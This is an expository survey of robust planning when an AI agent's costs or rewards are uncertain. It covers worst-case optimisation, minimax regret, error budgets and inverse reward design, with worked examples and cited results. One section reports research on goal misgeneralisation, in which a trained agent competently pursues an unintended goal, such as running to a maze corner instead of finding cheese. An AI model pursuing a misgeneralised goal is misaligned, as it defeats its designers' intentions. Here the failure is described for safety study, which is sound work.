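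An agent that always starts in state 2 should play safe, because the gamble could lose one point. Now suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either state. If it always plays safe in state 2, its average return could be as low as 0, when $t=1$. If it gambles half the time in state 2, its average return is 0.25 whatever $t$ is. The gamble protects the agent because its return is high when state 1's return is low. An agent that revised its plan after starting in state 2 would play safe and lose this protection.

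The example depends on a link between the costs in the two states. If the costs in each state vary independently of the others, one policy can again be best from every starting state.

### Why uncertain dynamics are harder

All these results rely on a policy having the same occupancy measure under every cost model. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the occupancy measure is too, so there is no single $d$ to put into the linear program. Grand-Clément notes that the best policy may then need memory, and that finding it is NP-hard even with two transition models. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

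Designers usually make the problem manageable by assuming that errors at different states, or at different state-action pairs, are independent. The agent can then work backwards one state at a time, assuming the worst at each. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) builds a single linear program for problems with uncertain rewards and transitions when errors are independent across state-action pairs. The program's size is polynomial for a fixed discount factor. If errors are independent only across states, the order of max and min still doesn't matter, but *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) points out that the best policies may all be randomised.

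Linear programs become impractical when the policy is a large neural network, so researchers often use gradient methods instead. These methods find the worst model for the current policy, change the policy slightly to do better under that model, and repeat. Several papers, including earlier work by Kitamura, claimed that this reliably leads to a nearly optimal policy for any compact uncertainty set. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the claim is false.

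Kitamura and colleagues' counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible transition models. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But a gradient method that starts at the second policy gets stuck there, because any small change that lowers the cost under one transition model raises it under the other, which makes the worst-case cost higher. They also prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard in general for a finite list of transition models.

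These failures don't occur when only the costs are uncertain. Suppose another occupancy measure has a better worst-case return than the current one. The worst-case return is concave, so it starts to rise immediately along the straight line from the current measure to the better one, and every point on that line belongs to some policy. Until it reaches the best policy, the agent can therefore always improve by making a small change. The proof by Kitamura and colleagues assumes that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. It guarantees that the agent eventually succeeds, but progress may be slow, since halving the error may take 16 times as many steps and the bound contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{18}$.

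Optimising for the worst case over a finite list of cost models is easy when the transitions are known. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard in general when the transitions are also uncertain, even if the transition errors are independent at every state-action pair.

### Uncertainty that changes nothing

A designer who distrusts every reward might allow each one to be wrong by up to $e$ in either direction, independently of the others. This has no effect on the agent. Whatever the policy, the worst case lowers every reward by $e$, and the shares in an occupancy measure add up to 1, so

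$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}U_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\left(\hat r(s,a)-e\right)=U_{\hat r}(\pi)-e$$

If every reward could be wrong by the same amount, every policy's worst-case return falls equally, and the best policy stays the best. If each of the delivery robot's rewards could be wrong by 15 points, its worst-case return would be −6.24 for driving fast and −7 for driving slowly. The robot would still drive fast, even though driving slowly is better if a workshop hour actually costs 20 points.

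The intervals matter if their widths differ. Suppose only the workshop cost is uncertain and lies between 5 and 20. Driving fast then has a worst-case return of 7.52, so the robot drives slowly, for a return of 8. When the intervals are independent, the problem always reduces to an ordinary one in which every reward takes its lowest value, and some deterministic policy is best.

Equal intervals also affect the agent's choice if it can finish its task and then earn a reward that is known exactly. The interval after the task has zero width, so the error adds to the cost of each step until the task is finished, which favours finishing early.

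The other way to make uncertainty matter is to link the errors. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, limit the total size of the errors, for example by requiring their squares to add up to at most $\alpha^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-case return is then

$$U_{\hat r}(\pi)-\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)^2}$$

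The worst-case errors are largest where the agent spends the most time, so the penalty is largest for an agent that always does the same thing. For example, suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with assumed rewards of 1 and 0.9 and $\alpha=0.5$. Always taking the first action guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Taking it with probability 4/7 guarantees 0.6, because the errors cannot lower both rewards by 0.5 at once. If each reward could independently be wrong by 0.5, the agent would always take the first action.

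Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) show in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that linking the cost errors only among the actions within each state is enough to make randomising worthwhile. Optimising for the worst case then amounts to penalising predictable choices in each state, much like entropy regularisation. Entropy regularisation is also a form of worst-case optimisation, but its uncertainty set changes with the policy.

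Replacing the inner minimisation with an explicit penalty can also greatly reduce computing time. In a five-by-five grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with a penalty, compared with 54.8 seconds with a method that solved a minimisation at every update.

### A cap as a worst case over weights

Designers sometimes limit a cost instead of giving it a weight. Let $C(\pi)$ be the average cost of a policy and $b$ the highest average that the designer will accept. The best policy within the cap solves

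$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[U_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-b\big)\Big]$$

If a policy exceeds the cap, a large enough weight $\lambda$ on the excess makes its score arbitrarily low. If it stays within the cap, its lowest score is the ordinary return, at $\lambda=0$. Imposing a hard cap is therefore equivalent to scoring each policy by its worst case over all non-negative weights.

This uncertainty set is unbounded, so the earlier argument for exchanging max and min does not cover it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the exchange still works if the rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the cap. The proof also uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures. This result supports a common training method that raises the weight while the agent exceeds the cap and lowers it while the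 agent is below the cap.

Suppose the courier may cause at most 2 units of wear per trip on average. The fastest policy takes A on a third of trips and C on the rest, which averages 8 hours. The matching weight is 1 hour per unit of wear, where A and C tie. A designer who used that weight without a cap could get any mixture of the two routes. A weight of 0.99 would give 6 units of wear per trip, and a weight of 1.01 would give none. Tightening the cap from 2 to 1.9 units adds only 0.1 hours to the average trip. In this example, a small error in the cap changes behaviour slightly, but a small error in the weight can switch the courier from one route to the other on every trip.

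Paternain and colleagues argue that a cap is often much simpler to specify than a weight, because it is hard to predict how much cost a given weight will produce. However, the designer still has to know how much cost is acceptable, and an agent may go all the way to the cap even for a small gain.

The exchange can fail if the agent is not allowed to randomise. A courier who must always take the same route can meet the cap only with route C, at 10 hours, while the best bound from any weight is still 8 hours. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains that the usual proof fails because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set, but it proves in another way that the gap is zero in the continuous-space problems it studies.

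### The cost of caution

The main objection to worst-case optimisation is that it is too cautious. One reason is that the uncertainty set may contain costs that could never occur together. In the example with two price lists, an hour or a unit of wear can cost 1.2 points, but not both at once. A designer who treated the two prices as independent would plan for both being 1.2. Routes A and C, and any mixture of them, would then appear to cost 12 points, so the designer would have no reason to choose the mixture that guarantees 10.67.

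The usual method of working backwards state by state can introduce this mistake unnoticed. Gadot and colleagues prove that, when errors in different states are linked, the method solves the problem for the smallest set that contains the original and in which the errors are independent. In one experiment, they trained policies without knowing how the true reward errors were correlated, then tested them on 1,000 sets of rewards. Limiting the total error gave a better average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes than limiting the error in each state separately, and the results were less sensitive to the size of the limit.

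Even an accurate set of cost models leaves out how likely each one is. If list 1 has only a 10 per cent chance of being right, always taking A costs 9.76 points on average, while the worst-case mixture costs 10.67. Ignoring probabilities makes more sense when an opponent chooses the costs, as with the hidden sensor, or when one bad score is decisive. McMahan and colleagues imagine a welding robot assessed by three judges, who care about speed, power use and precision. Any one of them can reject the robot, so it needs to make its lowest score as high as possible, however well it does with the other two judges.

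Optimising for the worst case can also miss easy gains. Suppose two policies both return 1 under the first cost model, while under the second model one returns 1 and the other 2. Both have a worst case of 1, so the method could select either, although one is clearly better. Grand-Clément's proof that a worst-case policy without this defect exists suggests choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, the one with the highest total return across all the models.

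That remedy only breaks ties, and a small difference in the worst case can still outweigh a large gain in other cases. If the courier's $w$ could be anything from 0.5 to 1.01, route A would cost between 7 and 10.06 hours, and route C would always cost 10. An agent optimising for the worst case would choose C, giving up a possible saving of three hours to avoid a possible loss of less than four minutes.

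## Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret avoids this kind of excessive caution by comparing each policy with the best policy for the same costs. When $w$ could be anything from 0.5 to 1.01, C could be up to 3 hours worse than A, but A could be at most 0.06 hours worse than C, so a courier who wants to limit regret takes A rather than C.

The definition has three stages:

$$\begin{aligned}
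\text{Regret}_r(\pi)&=\max_{\pi'}U_r(\pi')-U_r(\pi)\\
\text{MR}(\pi)&=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \text{Regret}_r(\pi)\\
\text{MMR}&=\min_{\pi}\ \text{MR}(\pi)
\end{aligned}$$

A policy's maximum regret (MR) is its largest regret across all cost models in the uncertainty set. The minimax regret policy has the smallest maximum regret, and this value is called MMR. If the true costs are in the set, no other policy can beat the minimax regret policy by more than MMR.

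*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) traces the rule to Niehans and Savage, two decision theorists of the mid-twentieth century. Regan and Boutilier note that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it.

### The courier's best hedge

Suppose again that $w$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. The regret of a fixed policy is its own cost minus the cost of the best route. The policy's cost is linear in $w$, and the best route's cost is the lowest of several straight lines, so the regret is convex in $w$. It is therefore largest at one end of the range, and the courier needs to check only the two ends.

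| Policy | Regret at $w=0.8$ | Regret at $w=1.2$ | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Always B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always C | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A or C with equal chance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best single route is B, and tossing a coin between A and C is better still.

No policy can do better than 0.6. Let $c(w)$ be the average cost of any policy, including one that randomises. The best routes cost 8.8 hours at $w=0.8$ and 10 at $w=1.2$, so the average of the policy's two regrets is

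$$\frac{c(0.8)+c(1.2)}{2}-\frac{8.8+10}{2}=c(1)-9.4\ \ge\ 10-9.4=0.6$$

The equality holds because $c$ is linear in $w$, and the inequality holds because every route costs at least 10 hours at $w=1$. If the average of two regrets is at least 0.6, the larger one is too.

Hedging also removes the courier's sudden switch from A to C. For a range from $l$ to $h$ with the tie at 1 inside it, the best mixture takes A with probability

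$$\frac{1-l}{h-l}$$

which is the share of the range in which A is the better route. Moving the whole range up by 0.02 reduces this share from 50 to 45 per cent. A courier who planned for the middle of the range could switch every trip from A to C after the same small change.

Halpern and Leung give a similar example, in which a delivery robot falls down some stairs and breaks either one cupcake or ten. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and count.

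| Action | Payoff if one broke | Payoff if ten broke |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Count | 5,001 | −4,999 |

Counting has a maximum regret of 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each of the other options. A robot that maximised its expected payoff would also count if the two cases were equally likely. But it would go back if the probability of ten breakages were 51 per cent, and carry on if that probability were 49 per cent.

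### Costs that every policy pays

Worst-case optimisation can give too much weight to a situation that is bad whatever the agent does. Suppose $w$ is either 0.8 or 1.2, and roadworks add 5 hours to every route whenever it is 0.8. The worst case for every route is now $w=0.8$, so a courier who optimises for it switches from C to A, even though the roadworks delay both routes equally. The regrets in the table stay the same, because the extra 5 hours cancel out.

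In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) see this as a good reason to use regret when planning infrastructure. For example, the cost of converting Britain's home heating to hydrogen could dominate a worst-case decision about how many power stations to build, even though it would be the same for every option. They also compared the two rules in a simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 for minimax regret, about 4 per cent lower than the 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

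The two rules also differ when a designer is equally unsure of every reward. Suppose two actions have assumed rewards of 1 and 0.9, and each reward could independently be wrong by 0.5. Worst-case optimisation always takes the first action, so its maximum regret is 0.9, the most by which the second action could be better. Minimising the largest regret means taking the first action only 55 per cent of the time, which reduces the maximum regret to 0.495.

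### Finding the policy

With a finite list of cost models $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and known transitions, minimax regret is hardly more difficult than the worst case. The designer first finds the best normalised return $v_i$ under each model, then solves a linear program over the polytope $\mathcal D$ of occupancy measures:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \delta\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v_i-\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\le\delta\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,K\\
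& d\in\mathcal D
\end{aligned}$$

Minimising the largest regret becomes difficult when the set of possible rewards is defined by limits on their values and has too many corners to list. For a fixed policy, the worst case is the minimum of a linear function over this set, which duality handles easily. But the largest regret is the maximum of a convex function, which can have separate peaks at many corners, so a search that only moves uphill may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard.

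Regan and Boutilier's method imagines an adversary who sees the agent's policy, then chooses a cost model and a rival policy to make the agent's loss as large as possible. The method keeps a short list of these pairs and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the pairs on the list.
2. Find the adversary's best reply to that policy among all cost models and rivals, and add it to the list.

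The procedure stops when the adversary's new reply causes no more regret than the pairs already on the list. Suppose the courier's list starts with only $w=0.8$ and rival A. The best policy against that pair is to take A, which gives no regret. The adversary replies with $w=1.2$ and rival C, for a regret of 1.2. The best policy against both pairs is the coin toss, with a regret of 0.6. The adversary cannot cause more regret than that, so the procedure stops.

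The list of replies usually stays short, and most of the improvement comes early. But each reply takes a lot of computation to find, because the adversary chooses the costs and the rival together, and the rival's return is the product of the two. Regan and Boutilier formulate this as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Theirs has a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. They tested it on random problems with 10 states and 5 actions and concluded that exact solutions were feasible only for small problems.

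Letting those variables take fractional values made the calculation much faster and changed the computed minimax regret by well under 10 per cent on average. Each calculation then took less than 3 seconds on a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which a system divides computing resources between two servers. Speed mattered because the researchers used the results to choose which questions to ask a user about the rewards.

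### Using only the policies that could be best

The adversary's rival is always a best policy for some cost model in the set, because any other rival would cause less regret under the same costs. Such policies are called nondominated, and the courier has two, A and C. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, compute the full list of these policies in advance. They then find the adversary's reply by solving a small linear program for each policy on the list, to find the costs that favour it most over the agent's policy. On problems with three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth of the time of the mixed-integer program, not counting the time to prepare the list.

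Their algorithm for preparing the list, πWitness, starts with one nondominated policy. It changes the policy's action in a single state and looks for a cost model under which the changed policy beats everything on the list. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for those costs. Regan and Boutilier prove that if any policy is missing, some single change will reveal one, so the list is complete when no change reveals another.

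The length of the list depends much more on how many unknown numbers determine the rewards than on the number of states. With two unknown numbers, the average list grew only from about 3 policies to 11 as the number of states rose from 4 to 64. With 64 states and more unknowns, it grew very quickly:

| Unknown numbers in the rewards | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
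|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list is often enough. Suppose that, for every cost model in the set, some policy on the list comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return. Regan and Boutilier prove that the maximum regret of the resulting policy is then at most $2\epsilon$ above the minimum. The bound can be tightened to $\epsilon$, because leaving out the other policies lowers the calculated maximum regret of any policy by at most $\epsilon$. In tests with 256 states and six unknown numbers, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. Finding them took just under two hours, but each later minimax regret calculation took less than half a second.

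Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to build the list. Their algorithm starts in one policy's cell, the set of cost models for which that policy is best. It computes the cell's boundaries from the inequalities that must hold for the policy to be optimal, then finds the best policy on the other side of each boundary. It repeats this for every new cell. The work per cell doesn't depend on how many policies the algorithm has already found, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of policies.

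Their approximate version follows random straight lines through the uncertainty set and collects the policies whose cells each line crosses. On problems with 64 states, four unknown numbers and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it came within 10 per cent of the true minimax regret in 19 seconds, while πWitness took 147 seconds. It came within 1 per cent in 33 seconds, which πWitness failed to do in 20 minutes. But it needed about ten times as many policies as πWitness to come within 10 per cent, because it doesn't search for the most useful ones first.

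### Uncertain consequences and small sets of policies

Minimising the largest regret is harder when the transition probabilities are uncertain too. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) split a policy's regret into the loss at each step, then work backwards through the steps, assuming the worst model at each one. They claim that this method is exact if the errors at different state-action pairs are independent.

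The claim fails even for a single choice between two actions with assumed rewards of 1 and 0.9, each of which could be wrong by 0.5. The method assumes an adversary who picks the rewards after seeing the agent's action, so randomising seems useless and the method always takes the first action, with a maximum regret of 0.9. Real rewards don't change in response to the action, so the best mixture of the two actions has a maximum regret of only 0.495. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the transition errors are independent, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely to exist. The method can still be a useful approximation.

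An alternative to hedging with a single policy is to prepare several and choose one later. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the true model becomes known just before the agent acts, but each policy needs approval or training in advance. A rescue team, for instance, may not have time to practise a separate plan for every possible pattern of blocked roads. The paper's algorithm, KAPS, divides the possible models into $k$ groups and searches for the best policy for each group, discarding any partial solution that is already too poor to be the best.

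In all six of their problem types, the largest fall in maximum regret came from adding a second policy. In two, the second policy eliminated regret entirely. Similarly, a single fixed route gives the courier a maximum regret of 0.7, but a courier who can use either A or C, and learns $w$ before leaving, has none.

KAPS also worked well when it could prepare only one policy. Within five minutes it proved that its answer was the best possible on 9 of 13 problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method. In a taxi problem, its maximum regret was 12.5, while a version of the method by Rigter and colleagues had 38.9. But KAPS searches only policies that never randomise, so it would give the courier route B rather than the coin toss.

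Assuming that the true model is known in advance is reasonable for some costs. One of the problems involved machine maintenance with uncertain prices for labour and materials, which a firm can look up on the day. The assumption is much less reasonable for costs that reflect what people value, since nobody can observe them directly. Engelen and colleagues instead let the agent try its prepared policies and learn which one earns the most. In a simulation of data-centre cooling, the largest regret they found fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. With ten policies, the agent had identified the best one in only about half the runs after 10,000 trials, though its choice was usually almost as good. If the agent scored these trials with the wrong costs, it would learn to choose the wrong policy.

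### Searching for situations that expose the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if the right and wrong goals nearly always call for the same behaviour during training. In a new situation, the agent still acts competently but pursues something its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether minimax regret can prevent this. Their adversary chooses the agent's situation but does not change the reward function.

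In one of their tasks, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs there does well in training. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the goal of finding the cheese from the wrong goal of reaching the corner. Let $\alpha$ be the share of these distinguishing mazes in training and $\beta$ their share after training. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and in a distinguishing maze some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal has a return more than $C$ below the best possible.

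Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so the theorems allow an error of $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, a policy can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training and still pursue the wrong goal perfectly afterwards, losing more than $\beta C$. A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible maximum regret loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of mazes. For example, if $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, ordinary training could produce a policy that loses more than 0.9, while the minimax regret policy would lose at most 0.01.

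The second result holds because the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze. This requirement is much stricter than a good average, which allows complete failure in one maze out of a hundred. The theorem does not show whether training can find the rare mazes.

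The researchers tested this in three small simulated worlds: the corner maze, a maze where the cheese is usually on a dish, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes with two methods that store high-regret mazes and train on them more often. One can only reuse mazes it has already drawn, while the other, ACCEL, also edits them.

Agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless distinguishing mazes made up about 10 per cent of the total in the corner and chest worlds, or 1 per cent in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent, and some at lower shares. When ACCEL used the exact regret, it did well in all three worlds at every non-zero share the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

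In practice, training has to estimate the regret, and the estimate was sometimes badly wrong. It compared the agent's recent results in a maze with its best result there so far. In the chest world, the distinguishing mazes have many keys but few chests, so the agent rarely did well in them by luck and its estimated regret was small. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when distinguishing mazes were too rare to turn up and the edits could not create them.

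These experiments assume that the reward is correct in the rare situations, where designers are often least sure of it. If the reward favoured the corner over the cheese, the search would find mazes where the mouse failed to reach the corner, and training on them would teach it to go there. Searching for high-regret situations can therefore correct what an agent learns from its reward, but not errors in the reward itself.

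### When an unused option changes the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can affect the decision. Suppose the courier must always take the same route. If only A and B are open, A's maximum regret is 0.5 and B's is 0.7, so the courier takes A. If only B and C are open, B's is again 0.7 and C's is 0.5, so the courier takes C. But when all three are open, the courier takes B, which lost both comparisons. Opening C alongside A and B therefore changes the choice from A to B, although the courier does not take C.

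*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that worst-case optimisation doesn't have this problem, because a policy's worst case is the same whatever else is available. Anderson and Zachary warn that bidders could exploit minimax regret when a public body uses it to choose between projects. For instance, a firm could submit an extra bid that is extremely cheap in one scenario and ruinous in the others. The extra bid would not win, but it would raise every other bid's regret in that scenario by the same large amount, so the genuine bid that is cheapest in that scenario would win.

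An option can have this effect only if it would be the best choice under some plausible costs. Otherwise the best return under each cost model stays the same, and so does every other option's regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive. Adding a route that takes 8 hours and causes 4 units of wear would not affect the courier, because A or C always has a lower cost.

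An agent's designer usually decides which actions are available, so deliberate manipulation is less of a concern than in public bidding. But giving the agent a new tool could change its behaviour even if it never used the tool. A designer who can assign a probability to each cost model can avoid this by minimising average regret instead of maximum regret. As Halpern and Leung note, this is the same as maximising expected return, because the best return under each cost model adds the same amount to every policy's average regret.

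## Where the set of cost models comes from and how large to make it

Worst-case optimisation and minimax regret both need an uncertainty set. Their guarantees may not hold if the true costs lie outside the set, and they can become weak if it is too large. Suppose the designer believes the courier's $w$ is between 0.8 and 0.95. Route A is best throughout that range, so the courier always takes it and loses 1.2 hours a trip if $w$ is really 1.2. Suppose instead that the designer allows anything from 0 to 10. The minimax regret policy then takes route C on nine trips in ten, but guarantees only that the average loss is at most 5.4 hours, on a job that never needs to cost more than 10 hours.

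### A budget for errors

A designer who gives every cost its own interval and plans for the worst case is allowing all the costs to be at their worst together. With hundreds of unrelated costs, this is extremely unlikely. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim proposed planning for at most $\Gamma$ of the $n$ uncertain numbers to differ from their assumed values. Their method works for any linear program, including the one for occupancy measures. Number the state-action pairs from 1 to $n$, and let $\hat r_i$ be the assumed reward at pair $i$ and $e_i$ the most by which it could be too high. The designer then solves

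$$\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\ \Big[\sum_{i} d_i\,\hat r_i\;-\;\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{i\in S} e_i\,d_i\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of pairs whose rewards are wrong. The amount subtracted is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest products $e_i d_i$. By duality, it equals the smallest value of $\Gamma z+\sum_i p_i$ for which $z$ and every $p_i$ are non-negative and $z+p_i\ge e_i d_i$ for every $i$. The problem is therefore still a linear program, with only $n+1$ extra variables.

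A budget can change an agent's choices even when equal, independent intervals would not. Suppose two actions have assumed rewards of 1 and 0.9, and either could be 0.5 too high. An agent with $\Gamma=1$, which allows for only one such error, chooses each action half the time. This guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.70, because a single error can affect only half of its choices.

Real errors don't keep to a budget, so the policy can do worse than the program promises. Bertsimas and Sim prove that, if the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of this is at most

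$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

To see why, we can write each error as a fraction of its limit, between −1 and 1. The budget already covers full errors in the $\Gamma$ largest products. The loss can exceed what the budget covers only if errors in the smaller products outweigh any shortfall in the larger ones. Algebra then shows that a weighted sum of the fractions, with no weight above 1, must exceed $\Gamma$. Independent errors mostly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that such a sum is far from zero, gives the formula.

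The necessary budget therefore grows only with the square root of $n$. To keep the probability below 1 per cent, the formula requires a budget of 31 for 100 costs and 304 for 10,000. For ten costs it requires a budget of ten, which is the same as setting no limit.

In one of Bertsimas and Sim's examples, a planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. Only the weights are uncertain, and each could be wrong by 10 per cent. The table uses a sharper version of their bound, which is close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $(\Gamma-1)/\sqrt n$.

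| Budget $\Gamma$ | Chance of overloading, at most | Value of the load | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.6% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.4% |
| Every item | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

The load is worth 5,592 with no protection. Full protection reduces that value by more than three times as much as lowering the risk to about one in 175, a risk most planners would presumably accept. A fractional budget lets one more item deviate part of the way.

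The low probabilities assume independent errors, but mistakes about costs are often related. If one faulty scale weighed all 200 items, and was equally likely to read 10 per cent too low or too high, the chance of overloading at a budget of 36.8 would be one half. Similarly, a wrong fuel price affects a robot's driving costs together, and reward models trained on similar data can share errors. In such cases the designer should budget for errors in the scale or the fuel price, not in each cost that depends on it.

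A fixed budget can also be too cautious for a plan that uses only a few of the costs. On a map with 100 uncertain roads, a budget of 31 allows every road on a 25-road route to have its worst-case cost at once. Poss (2013) lets the budget depend on the solution and derives some of these variable budgets from Bertsimas and Sim's bounds. Applying the formula above to 25 roads instead of 100 gives a budget of 16.

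### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The budget doesn't help a designer decide which costs to distrust. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gets this information from the environments the designer had in mind when writing the objective. Designers usually adjust an objective until the agent behaves well in those environments, so the agent can treat the stated objective as evidence about good behaviour there and stay uncertain about everything else.

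Suppose the reward for a trajectory $\xi$ (a sequence of states and actions) is $\theta^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ counts features such as squares of grass crossed and $\theta$ gives their weights. The designer's true weights are $\theta$, the stated ones are $\hat\theta$, and the training environment is $M$. Inverse reward design assumes that

$$P(\hat\theta\mid\theta,M)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb E\big[\theta^{\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat\theta,M)\big]\Big)$$

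The expectation is the true reward the agent would earn in $M$ if it followed the stated objective. Designers are therefore more likely to write objectives that work well in training, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they do so. Applying Bayes' rule to the stated weights gives a probability distribution over the true ones.

Suppose the courier's designer wrote $w=0.5$ after testing only jobs with a choice between A and C, but could have written anything from 0 to 2. Every value below 1 would have sent the courier along A. If all values from 0 to 2 seemed equally likely beforehand, the courier should conclude that $w$ is below 1 with 88 per cent probability at $\beta=1$, and 99 per cent at $\beta=10$. It would conclude the same if the designer had written 0.3 or 0.9. On a new job where avoiding 6 units of wear takes only 4.2 extra hours, the right choice depends on whether $w$ is above 0.7, and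 the designer's 0.5 doesn't settle that.

The probabilities take a lot of computation because they must add up to 1 over all the objectives the designer could have written, and the agent has to plan for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample the objectives or use a shortcut based on inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent works out how it would behave in training under the stated objective, then treats that behaviour as $\beta$ human demonstrations.

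The main example is a robot whose designer expects only dirt and grass, but which then encounters lava. No trajectory in training crosses lava, so lava's feature count is always zero and its weight drops out of the formula. The objective therefore gives the robot no information about lava. A robot that took the objective literally would treat the missing penalty as a penalty of zero and drive straight across.

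Being uncertain about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it, because maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that learns from demonstrations and knows every reward on a grid fairly precisely, except at one tile. Going through the tile has an expected value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going round, so an agent that plans for the average goes through. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of going through to 2.7, and the agent goes round.

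Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the distribution and plan for the worst of them. The sample is the uncertainty set, and its size affects how cautious the robot is. If the weight on lava is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the lowest of ten samples averages about −15, and the lowest of 1,000 averages about −32.

They found it better to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole trajectory. This is more cautious, since the costs can change from step to step, but it needs only one unfavourable sample for each type of terrain. Taking the worst case once needs a single sample that is unfavourable for every type.

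Worst-case planning also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If somebody redefines the features so that one action scores zero on all of them, that action earns zero under every sampled weight, and the agent will take it unless the other action is better under all of the samples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues correct for this by measuring rewards relative to a reference, and the average behaviour in training worked best as the reference. Minimax regret doesn't need a reference, because such shifts cancel out.

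In the experiments, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava. When the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided lava using inverse reward design. The method also helped when the robot had two sensors that agreed in training but one of them mistook lava for the target in testing. The robot headed for the target that both sensors recognised.

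In a harder test, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each square and no feature for lava. The method still worked well when the designer's objective was a linear function of those measurements, because some of the weights consistent with training penalised whatever made lava look different. It did much worse when the objective used the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and the target. The classifier had to put lava in one of these categories, and sometimes labelled it as the target.

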